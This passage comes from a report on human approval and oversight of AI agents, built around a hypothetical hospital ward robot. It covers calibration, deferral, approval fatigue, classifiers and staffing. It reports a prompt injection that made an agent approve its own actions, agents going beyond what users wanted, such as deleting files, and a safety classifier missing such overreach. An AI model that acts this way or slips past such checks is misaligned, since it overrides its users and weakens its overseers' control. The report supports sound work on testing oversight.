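A high target also needs a lot of data. To keep errors below 1 in 1,000, the basic method needs at least 999 calibration scenarios. With only 400, it would keep every option, so the robot would always ask.

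The guarantee also requires new scenarios to come from the same distribution as the calibration set. If the hospital collected its 400 requests on a surgical ward and then moved the robot to a children's ward, the guarantee would no longer apply. The robot would keep using the old cut-off, and nothing in the method would warn staff. New drug packaging, a different shift pattern or a new model could also break the guarantee.

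*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains a small language model to leave fewer options open, so that the robot asks fewer questions. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, the system asked at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. The rate rose with the target, from 1% of steps at a target of 85% to 13.3% at 96%.

They then tested the model in a different setting, with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars in place of keys, balls and boxes. It still produced correct plans in 98.1% of 80 scenarios, receiving help when it asked. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a small test of a single change in setting, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee the same result after a different change.

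Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) address one of KnowNo's gaps in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They calibrate on whether the robot finishes the whole task, so failed movements count too. Their system, R2-VLA, predicts how far each of the robot's movements will differ from an expert's and asks when the prediction exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, they run the robot on practice tasks with many candidate values, keep only those with strong statistical evidence that the failure rate is low enough, and pick the one that leads to the fewest questions.

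In simulation, R2-VLA met its success target in 11 of 12 settings and reached 78.9% against a target of 80% in the other. With one of the three robot models, R2-VLA averaged 72% success, compared with 65.5% when the robot asked just as often but at random moments, so the timing of the questions mattered.

These figures are far from what a hospital would need. The targets ranged from 35% to 80%, and the robot asked at 14% to 66% of its decision points. A separate AI policy stood in for the human expert, so the results don't show how a tired nurse would answer that many questions.

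R2-VLA can store the expert's corrections and use them in later tasks. In the simulations, this helped the robot succeed more often and ask fewer questions. But each update changes how the robot behaves, so Liu and colleagues recalibrate the threshold on fresh tasks every time. A ward robot that learned from nurses' corrections would need the same recalibration.

### Deferring to the person who does better

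A robot can be unsure about a case that a person would find just as hard. Learning-to-defer methods train a system to decide which cases to pass to a human expert. The training data can include how the expert did on similar cases, so the system can learn to defer where the expert is likely to do better than it would.

*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* reviews several medical schemes that divide cases between software and clinicians according to how confident the software is. In one breast-screening study, the software reported scans on its own when it was confident they were normal. It passed the rest to a radiologist and gave a warning if the radiologist missed something it was confident about. Compared with radiologists working alone, sensitivity (the share of cancers found) rose by 2.6% and specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared)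 by 1.0%. Another scheme, CoDoC, relies on the software whenever it is confident and on the clinician otherwise. The paper objects that some decisions matter too much to leave to software, however confident it is.

The paper proposes six criteria instead of confidence alone: the type of task, the clinical context, the importance of the decision, the software's confidence, the software's known weaknesses, and clinicians' known weaknesses. It applies them to COBIx, the bowel-biopsy software, which sorts images into one normal and four abnormal categories. The table shows the proposed routes.

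| Case | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Blurred or folded image, or tissue from outside the large bowel | Pathologist alone |
| Suspected transplant complication that COBIx has not learned to detect | Pathologist alone |
| Confident normal result, and the camera examination was normal | COBIx alone |
| Confident normal result, but the camera examination was abnormal | Pathologist |
| Confident abnormal result | Pathologist, with the software's category and urgency |
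| Uncertain result | Pathologist, who may ask to see the software's prediction |

This approach fits the cost formula well. A wrong "normal" can leave a cancer untreated, so H is much higher than for a wrong "abnormal", which a pathologist will correct. The camera examination also gives separate evidence about p. The hypothetical ward robot could apply this to pain scores by asking a nurse to confirm a low score when the patient's pulse has risen sharply.

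The workflow may save less work than it seems to. About 30% to 40% of large-bowel biopsies are normal, but those are usually the quickest to read, so removing a third of the cases would save less than a third of the work. Trainees might also see too few normal biopsies to learn what normal looks like. The paper proposes the workflow but reports no trial of it.

### Using a model to decide what needs approval

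Learning to defer requires examples of when deferring was right, and these are scarce for agents that handle open-ended tasks. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The researchers had no reliable record of when the agent should interrupt its user, so they used informal testing to write its instructions for when to ask.

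The prototype uses a filter called an action guard to decide when the agent needs approval. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, never or maybe irreversible. The agent must ask before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but can scroll without asking. Clicking a button is a "maybe", because it could show the next page or place an order. A language model judges whether the user needs to approve each "maybe" action.

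The hypothetical ward robot could treat messages to patients similarly. Questions about medicines and symptoms would still go to a nurse, and a model would judge whether less obvious messages, such as an answer about what is in the soup, need approval. No nurse would see a message that the model wrongly lets through, so the hospital should have staff check a sample of the messages sent without approval.

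Twelve people tried Magentic-UI in a study. Several saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while others wanted to approve more actions than necessary. Participants wanted to approve payments, and some wanted the system to ask more questions when a request was vague. Several asked for a third choice besides approving or refusing. With such a choice, a nurse could tell a ward robot to bring the dressings after the doctor's round.

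The researchers also tried 24 attacks, including fake update notices and web pages with hidden instructions, and none succeeded with the normal protections on. Those protections included isolated software environments as well as the action guard, so the test doesn't show how well the model's judgement would work alone. With the protections switched off, text planted on a web page could make the agent log into its own control page and approve its own actions. The ward robot's accounts should therefore have no access to the system nurses use to approve its requests.

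## Making human approval a real check

Asking a nurse to approve actions protects patients only if the nurse rejects the wrong ones. In the cost formula, r is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, and a hospital can't assume that r is high just because its reviewers are qualified. Approval fatigue (approving requests without reading them when there are many and most are harmless) and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too much) both lower r.

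### What people approve

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Many users stop answering approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets these patterns as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That suits a programmer, who can restore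 an earlier version of a file, but a nurse might interrupt a ward robot only after a patient has swallowed the wrong tablet.

Few agent actions are that final. Anthropic had a Claude model classify nearly a million actions taken by its business customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about three of the hypothetical ward robot's 400 daily actions would be irreversible, and a nurse could review each one properly. But nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software work, and a robot that hands out medicines would have a higher share of irreversible actions.

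Even a perfect reviewer has a high acceptance rate when nearly every request is fine, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are bad. One nurse refuses 70 requests, including all ten bad ones. Another refuses 70 at random and catches fewer than one of the ten on average. Both nurses accept 93% of requests, and the hospital can tell them apart only if it knows which requests were bad.

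Anthropic later tested whether people would refuse a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a nurse with a patient. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make an automatic alternative the default. Still, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

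People who are careful in other work may not be careful approvers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more often than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. These results are self-reported, but they give no reason to think that high stakes alone will make people review actions closely before approving them.

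### Medication alerts

Hospital staff have long dismissed messages from software. When a doctor orders two drugs that interact, the prescribing system may show an alert, which the doctor can accept or override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of danger to patients. Only five of the studies examined clinical outcomes.

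Doctors are sometimes right to override an alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 59.6% of the time. Their most common reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which is sensible after one high reading.

An older study, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined whether overrides were appropriate. The researchers randomly picked eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates in a group of primary care practices. They judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. A hospital that looked only at these clinicians' override rates couldn't have known that most of their overrides were appropriate, or found the dangerous ones.

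Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. They propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. They add that if staff override every type of alert at a similar rate, there are probably too many alerts. If staff wrongly override one type more than others, that alert may be badly designed.

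The forcefulness of an alert also seems to matter. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that at one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.91% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99% (517 of 52,146). The three levels covered different problems, so forcefulness doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a robot's request that staff are free to ignore would probably do little better than the reminders.

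### When the machine answers first

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, the opposite of what a doctor does when overriding an alert. People reviewing an approval request are prone to this bias because the robot has already proposed an answer.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a controlled study of this by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

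| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The study doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in another simulation, with 223 health professionals, accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI advice than with none. The same review finds that the AI's explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

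Evidence from real clinics is less alarming. In a randomised trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. There was no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying its assessments. But the researchers didn't deliberately give doctors wrong advice, so the trial can't show how many errors the doctors would have caught.

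Automation bias can also make people miss what the machine leaves out. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. A nurse on the hypothetical ward could approve a wrong dose, or stop checking whether patients are drowsy because the robot usually reports it. Better approval requests can prevent only errors of commission.

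### Replacing most requests with a classifier

To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic created a setting called auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, answers most approval requests in the user's place. Fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files. The classifier then quickly judges each remaining action, leaning towards refusal, and reasons at length only about those it is inclined to refuse. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

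Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, and it blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Without the longer reasoning, its quick decision would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over the decisions. The person therefore sees few requests, and each one is a sign that something is wrong.

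The 17% is a rough estimate because it represents about nine misses in 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

Newer results look better, but they don't replace the 17% for an agent that is trying to help and goes too far, because they come from different kinds of tests. In the study with 1,053 testers, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks, designed to find weaknesses, into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

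The tester study also shows that a tired person may catch few of the commands a classifier misses. The classifier let through 116 of the planted commands, and the testers had refused only six of those, or about 5%. They did worse on these commands than on the whole set. A hospital that had a nurse confirm everything its classifier allowed might get almost no added protection.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in the original test, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up" hasn't agreed to a permanent deletion. The ward robot could likewise treat "sort out bed 12's transport" as permission to cancel the ride. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

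Other companies have built similar classifiers. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the classifier in the coding tool Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. These figures show that it rarely interrupts people, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions it lets through.

### What the reviewer needs to see

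Some bad approvals happen because the request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better approval requests help reviewers. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what the user said and how the agent made the file.

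One study divided 80 volunteers equally among four versions of the request. Each person made 12 decisions, six of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
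| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising the facts may have helped further, by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Organising them didn't help when the problem depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either version. Reviewers on a ward would also see far fewer bad requests than the one in two in this study, and might be less alert.

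An approval request should describe a command's effects, because the same command can do different things in different places. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a "clean" command that deletes temporary files in one project and all the source code in another. Their system first runs each command in an isolated copy and shows an AI approver what changed. In tests that hid the harm inside a tool, the rate of harmful outcomes was 7.8% with their system, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. The result may not carry over to human approvers, since the approver was an AI.

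### How to write a request

A request for the ward robot should have six parts:

1. **The exact action.** Name the patient, the item and the time, and use the plainest verb. If any detail changes after approval, the gateway should ask again.
2. **The evidence.** Show the records behind the proposal, with their times and a way to open them. The policy check should copy these from the hospital's systems, not from the robot's proposal.
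3. **What is uncertain.** Show missing or conflicting information as a gap, so that the reviewer doesn't take silence for safety.
4. **What cannot be undone.** *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise suggests that permission requests show how recoverable an action is.
5. **Who is qualified to answer.** Send the request to a role that has the knowledge and the legal authority to decide, and don't let others answer it.
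6. **What happens if nobody answers.** Set a deadline, a second person to call and a safe default. Silence should never count as approval.

There is some evidence for the fifth part. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, a review, found that of the common ways to redesign medication alerts, only tailoring them to the roles of pharmacists and prescribers appeared to make prescribers accept more of them. Requiring a reason for each override didn't. (Acceptance isn't the same as a correct decision, so this evidence is indirect.)

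Suppose the robot proposes to cancel a patient's ride home because her medicines are late. A bad request would read: "Transport for bed 12 needs updating due to a delay. Approval recommended. OK / Cancel." The word "updating" hides the cancellation, and the recommendation encourages automation bias. The "Cancel" button is also ambiguous, because a hurried nurse could press it either to stop the robot or to cancel the ride.

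The table shows a better request. All the details are invented.

| Part | What the nurse sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Cancel the 3 p.m. wheelchair ride home for Anna Reyes, bed 12. No other ride is booked. |
| Evidence | Pharmacy record, 1:05 p.m.: discharge medicines ready at 4:30 p.m. Doctor's note, 9:40 a.m.: can go home today. |
| Uncertain | Whether the pharmacy can prepare the medicines sooner. Whether she needs a dose before tonight. |
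| Cannot be undone | The company will give her place away. Its next wheelchair ride is at 10 a.m. tomorrow, so she would stay another night. |
| Who can answer | The nurse in charge of ward 5 or the discharge nurse |
| If nobody answers by 2 p.m. | The ride stays booked, and the robot calls the nurse in charge. |
| Choices | Cancel the ride / Keep the ride / Do something else |

A nurse who reads this may see a better option than cancelling or keeping the ride, and ask the pharmacy to prepare these medicines first. The default keeps the ride because staff can still cancel it at 2:15, but may not be able to get it back once it is cancelled. The phone call is also necessary because the patient might otherwise leave without her medicines.

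The longer request takes perhaps half a minute to read, so the hospital can't use it for every decision. If the robot sent one for each box of gloves, nurses would soon stop reading the requests about patients.

### Testing the reviewers

The most direct way to test whether approvers catch errors is to plant some, as Anthropic did. The hospital adds a false request to the real ones, such as a dose whose label doesn't match the wristband, and records whether the nurse refuses it. The gateway must be set never to carry out a planted request, even if the nurse approves it. The hospital should tell the nurse straight away that it was a test, so that the nurse doesn't phone the pharmacy or delay a real dose because of it.

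The planted errors should resemble mistakes the robot makes, and they should arrive at different points in a shift, since the testers in Anthropic's study did much worse after 50 requests. They should also be rare. If a ward has 40 requests a day and one is normally bad, planting five more would make nurses unusually alert, and the test would overstate how many errors they usually catch. The hospital should also add some unusual but correct requests, because otherwise a nurse who refuses everything odd would get a perfect score.

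Rare tests take time to produce a useful estimate. With one planted error every two days, the ward would have 15 after a month. If nurses caught 12, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 93%. After six months, with 72 of 90 caught, it would run from about 71% to 87%. These numbers are too small to rank individual nurses, and staff who expect punishment may start refusing anything doubtful. The hospital should tell staff that it runs these tests and use the results to judge the process.

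Planted errors test only for the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant. To find others, the hospital can use blinded second review, in which a second qualified person decides a sample of past requests using the information available at the time, without knowing the first answer or what happened next. The sample must include approvals as well as refusals, because the dangerous mistakes are among the approvals. If 1% of approvals are wrong, a random sample of 200 approvals will contain only about two wrong ones, so the hospital should sample irreversible actions more heavily.

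The two reviewers can also agree often even if neither reads the requests. If each approves 97% of requests and refuses the rest at random, they will agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94). The hospital should therefore look at the cases where they disagree and have a third person settle them.

Reading times are the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to misread. A nurse who answers a 100-word request in two seconds hasn't read it, but may have been beside the patient and already known the answer. A nurse who takes four minutes may have been helping someone else. The pattern across many requests is more useful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues used completion times to screen survey responses. Among people recruited through social media and referrals, they found two overlapping groups, one much faster than the other, and excluded responses completed in under 13 minutes. A ward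 could look for a similar cluster of very fast approvals and send those cases to second review. Forcing nurses to wait ten seconds before approving would lengthen the recorded times but wouldn't make them read the requests.

Together, the measures can help explain why reviewers miss errors. If nurses catch 85% of planted errors in the first month but 60% in the fifth, and answer faster, the ward is probably sending too many requests. If they catch 60% from the start without rushing, the requests may leave out something they need, or the nurses may need training.

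### Do oversight rules give false comfort?

Critics argue that rules requiring human oversight make people feel safe without making them safer. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* makes this argument, although it also finds the data more nuanced than its title suggests. On this view, the regulator is satisfied by a named approver, the hospital stops looking for better protection, and the patient assumes that a nurse has checked. But the nurse is approving the 60th request of the shift and may be blamed when one goes wrong.

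The evidence supports this argument. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Medication alerts have existed for decades, but Melissa Baysari, a human factors expert at the University of Sydney, says there is limited evidence that they change practice or improve patients' outcomes, according to *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* in Australian Pharmacist.

The best reply is that these failures are evidence against untested approval, and a hospital can test its approval process and improve it. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people approved 55% of bad requests when they were given a short description and 24% when they were given well-organised evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they show that users do object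 when the question is worth their attention. A rule could therefore require a hospital to show what share of planted errors its reviewers catch, instead of only naming a reviewer.

Even the best version in that study let through about a quarter of the bad requests, so approval can't be the only protection when an action could kill a patient. The hospital still needs the barcode check and the fixed limits.

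A hospital that tests human approval with planted errors must also be willing to act on a bad result. Suppose nurses catch only half of the errors when the ward robot asks to hand over a dose, and a better request and fewer interruptions don't help. The hospital should then move the handover from "ask first" to "never" and have a nurse give every dose.

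## How many people oversight needs

A hospital needs staff with enough time to approve robots' decisions carefully. The number depends mostly on how often the robots request help and how long each answer takes. The hospital also has to decide how long a robot may wait for an answer.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military robot swarms, credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich (2003) and defines it as

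fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT.

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unaided before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to help it. If a robot works alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of help, fan-out is (8 + 2)/2 = 5, so one person can help five robots in turn and get back to the first just as it needs help again.

Interaction time should include the time a person needs to understand the situation. *FleetScape* (2026) used timings from pilot tests to plan a study of drone supervision. Replanning a drone's route took about 51 seconds. Taking manual control took 33 seconds, plus 5 seconds to understand the situation. Launching a recharged drone took little more than those 5 seconds. Each drone needed some kind of help about every 263 seconds, which implies a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones per person.

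Suppose each ward robot sends 12 requests an hour and a person needs 2 minutes to answer each one. Each robot then takes 24 minutes of the person's time an hour. If the person spends 80% of each hour answering requests, those 48 minutes are enough for two robots. If each robot sends only one request an hour, the same person can serve 24 robots.

This assumes that the person has no other work. A ward nurse who can spare 6 minutes an hour could serve only three of the robots that send one request an hour. A remote supervisor could serve more of them and could free a robot stuck at a lift, but couldn't examine a patient who seems too drowsy to swallow. The hospital should therefore count the requests that need a nurse separately from those a remote supervisor can answer.

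Experiments also suggest that adding robots eventually stops helping much. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which people directed simulated robots in a search. The benefit levelled off at about 8 robots, though Olsen and Wood thought the number depended heavily on the task. Earlier research cited in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* found that one operator could command 8 to 12 robots. None of these experiments involved patients, so neither figure is a suitable staffing rule for a hospital.

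Robots can also do worse when they share a supervisor. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), a person guided robots through cluttered scenes, one at a time or four at once. With a limit of five minutes per scene, 20 scenes could take up to 100 minutes of the person's time one at a time, or 25 minutes in groups of four. When the robots shared a supervisor, they took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often, and the system waited an average of 15 seconds for the person's input.

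### Waiting for an answer

Fan-out is an average, but requests for help arrive unevenly. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help a single robot needed while learning each of four tasks, and estimates from this that ten robots would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. The paper did not test ten robots together, and it warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts arrive at once or how long a robot waits.

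The standard single-server queue gives a rough estimate of the wait. It assumes that requests arrive at random, that most are quick to handle but a few take much longer, and that one person answers them in order. If the person is busy for a share ρ of the time and an average request takes S minutes, the mean wait before the person starts on a request is

wait = S × ρ / (1 − ρ).

With two-minute requests, the mean wait is 2 minutes when the person is 50% busy, 8 minutes at 80% and 18 minutes at 90%. The wait rises steeply because a person who is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear a backlog. To cut the wait from 8 minutes to 2, the hospital would have to reduce the number of robots per person from 24 to 15.

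Some requests wait much longer than the average. When the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, about one request in nine waits more than 20 minutes, compared with about one in 300 when the reviewer is busy 50% of the time. For each average wait, the table shows which of the hypothetical ward robot's requests could be delayed that long.

| Hypothetical request | Mean wait of 8 minutes | Mean wait of 2 minutes |
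|---|---|---|
| Buy dressings from a new supplier for next week | Fine | Fine |
| Change a ride home | Fine if the pick-up is hours away | Fine unless the vehicle is about to arrive |
| Hand over a routine tablet | Too slow, because the robot can't do other work and the patient may fall asleep | Usually fine |
| Steady a patient while a nurse turns them | Too slow | Too slow; the nurse at the bedside should approve it |
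| Pass on a question about chest pain | Dangerous | Dangerous; the robot should call a nurse immediately |

The formula assumes that robots keep working and sending new requests while earlier ones wait. If the 24 robots stopped work until someone answered, they would send fewer requests, and the mean wait would fall to about 4 minutes. But the hospital would lose the work the robots could have done while waiting. The formula underestimates the wait when requests share a cause. If a lift breaks down, for example, a dozen robots may ask for help within a minute.

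Supervisors can shorten the wait by sharing a queue. If two people each look after their own 24 robots and are busy 80% of the time, the mean wait is 8 minutes. If they answer requests from all 48 robots in a single queue, it falls to about 3.6 minutes, because a request waits only when neither person is free. Both people are as busy as before.

### Remote staff in real fleets

Robotaxi companies use shared queues of this kind. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, and six other companies described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. In its letter, Waymo reports that it has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives similar figures and adds that the agents don't continuously monitor vehicles. When a vehicle requests help, an available agent from the pool responds, usually for a few seconds.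 Waymo says the vehicle resolves most requests before an agent answers.

Waymo has about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty, but some may be parked or charging, and Waymo keeps the number an agent supports at once confidential. Rides are a better basis for comparison. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so agents' time on duty averages less than two minutes per ride.

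Information about delivery robots is less precise. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K* (2026), an annual report to investors, describes a fleet of more than 2,000 pavement robots at the end of 2025. One remote supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once and help at places such as road crossings. If a robot breaks down, a worker goes to it. In January 2026, Serve bought Diligent Robotics, the maker of the hospital robot Moxi, but the filing's business description gives no supervision ratio for either fleet. Serve had 380 employees at the end of 2025, and 49% worked in operations, which is about one operations worker for every 11 robots. That figure covers all shifts and includes people who never supervise a robot remotely, so it's only a rough guide to the labour needed.

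An employer also has to hire more people than it needs on duty at once. May Mobility, a self-driving vehicle company, gives its remote staff a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and a 30-minute lunch, which leaves 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work per shift. If a hospital did the same and its staff worked five shifts a week, it would need about five people to keep one post filled day and night, before allowing for holidays and illness.

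The number of vehicles a person can support also depends on what that person does. Waymo's and Aurora's staff give advice, which the vehicle can reject. An Aurora truck is designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers its request. At Motional, another robotaxi company, a vehicle in an unusual situation can stop and propose a plan for a person to approve. May Mobility's staff can approve plans that go beyond the vehicle's "pre-approved driving behavior", much as a nurse can approve an action outside the ward robot's delegation envelope. At both companies, the vehicle runs its own safety check before carrying out an approved plan.

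Tesla also lets its staff drive a car remotely, but only as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles per hour. A person who is driving one car can't help another, so frequent remote driving would sharply reduce the number of cars each person can oversee.

Wrong advice from a remote assistant can cause a vehicle to do something dangerous. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites a federal investigation of a Waymo vehicle that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) rejects the industry's distinction between advising and driving and argues that the robotaxi and its remote assistant must be acceptably safe together. A hospital could apply this by testing its robots with the staff who would support them on a busy night.

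All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their remote staff intervene. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate a fleet's fan-out or tell whether it is improving.

### Time saved and time added

Hospitals often buy delivery robots to save staff time. In Children's Hospital Association's *Health Care Robots* (2023), a hospital reports that the delivery robot Moxi made more than 1,400 deliveries in two and a half months and saved staff 900 hours, or about 39 minutes per delivery. The hospital's chief pharmacy officer puts the saving lower, at 20 to 30 minutes per delivery, or about 470 to 700 hours in total.

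Neither figure comes from a controlled measurement, and both look high given the reported distance. Moxi travelled 73 miles in total, averaging about 84 metres per delivery, which a person can walk in little more than a minute. Waiting for lifts and finding someone to take the medicine could explain some of the remaining time, and the reported distance could also be wrong.

A delivery robot's net saving is the staff time it saves minus the time staff spend helping it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivery saves a porter 20 minutes. Loading takes 3 minutes, unloading takes 2, and one delivery in ten needs a 10-minute rescue, which adds an average of 1 minute. The average net saving is 14 minutes. If a pharmacist does the loading, the hospital also replaces some of the porter's time with more expensive time. The hospital could measure this by timing staff on the same routes with and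 without the robot and recording each time someone helps it.

Hospital staff expect more capable agents to need supervision too. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, researchers interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The interviewees expected agents to reduce routine work such as scheduling and documentation, but several thought monitoring them would take up some of the time saved. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," one nurse said. The researchers call this "second-order workload", which includes checking what the agent has done, correcting its errors and dealing with cases it can't handle.

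Some interviewees also worried about having to stay alert all the time. One nurse expected to find it hard to switch off after work, because the system would still be running in the background. Fan-out doesn't include this burden, since it counts only the time people spend helping robots. A hospital might reduce the burden by making one named person responsible for the robots on each shift. Similarly, when a human agent logs out for a break, Waymo's system automatically gives the work to someone else.

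The German study records what people expect, not how much work agents create. The interviewees were volunteers, and each heard a standard description of agentic AI before answering. The researchers also cite a 2026 review of AI tools in healthcare. In that review, some tools that draft consultation notes reduced mental workload, while results for diagnostic and decision-support tools were mixed.

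### Reducing the number of requests

If robots send more help requests than staff can handle, a hospital can hire more people or use fewer robots. Zoox, a robotaxi company, tracks how busy its remote workers are and, if necessary, brings in more staff or makes fewer robotaxis available. A hospital could similarly stop giving its robots new tasks when too many requests are waiting.

It could also change the way people review requests. Suppose the hospital's robots send 60 requests a day, made up of 25 ride changes, 20 medicine handovers and 15 supply orders from the usual supplier. At 2 minutes each, reviewing them takes 120 minutes a day. The table compares four ways to reduce that time, using invented numbers.

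| Method | Hypothetical example | Review time saved | What the hospital gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batching | The ward manager reviews all 15 orders at 3 p.m. and needs 30 seconds to get oriented once, not 15 times | 7 minutes | Speed, because an order sent at 4 p.m. waits until the next day |
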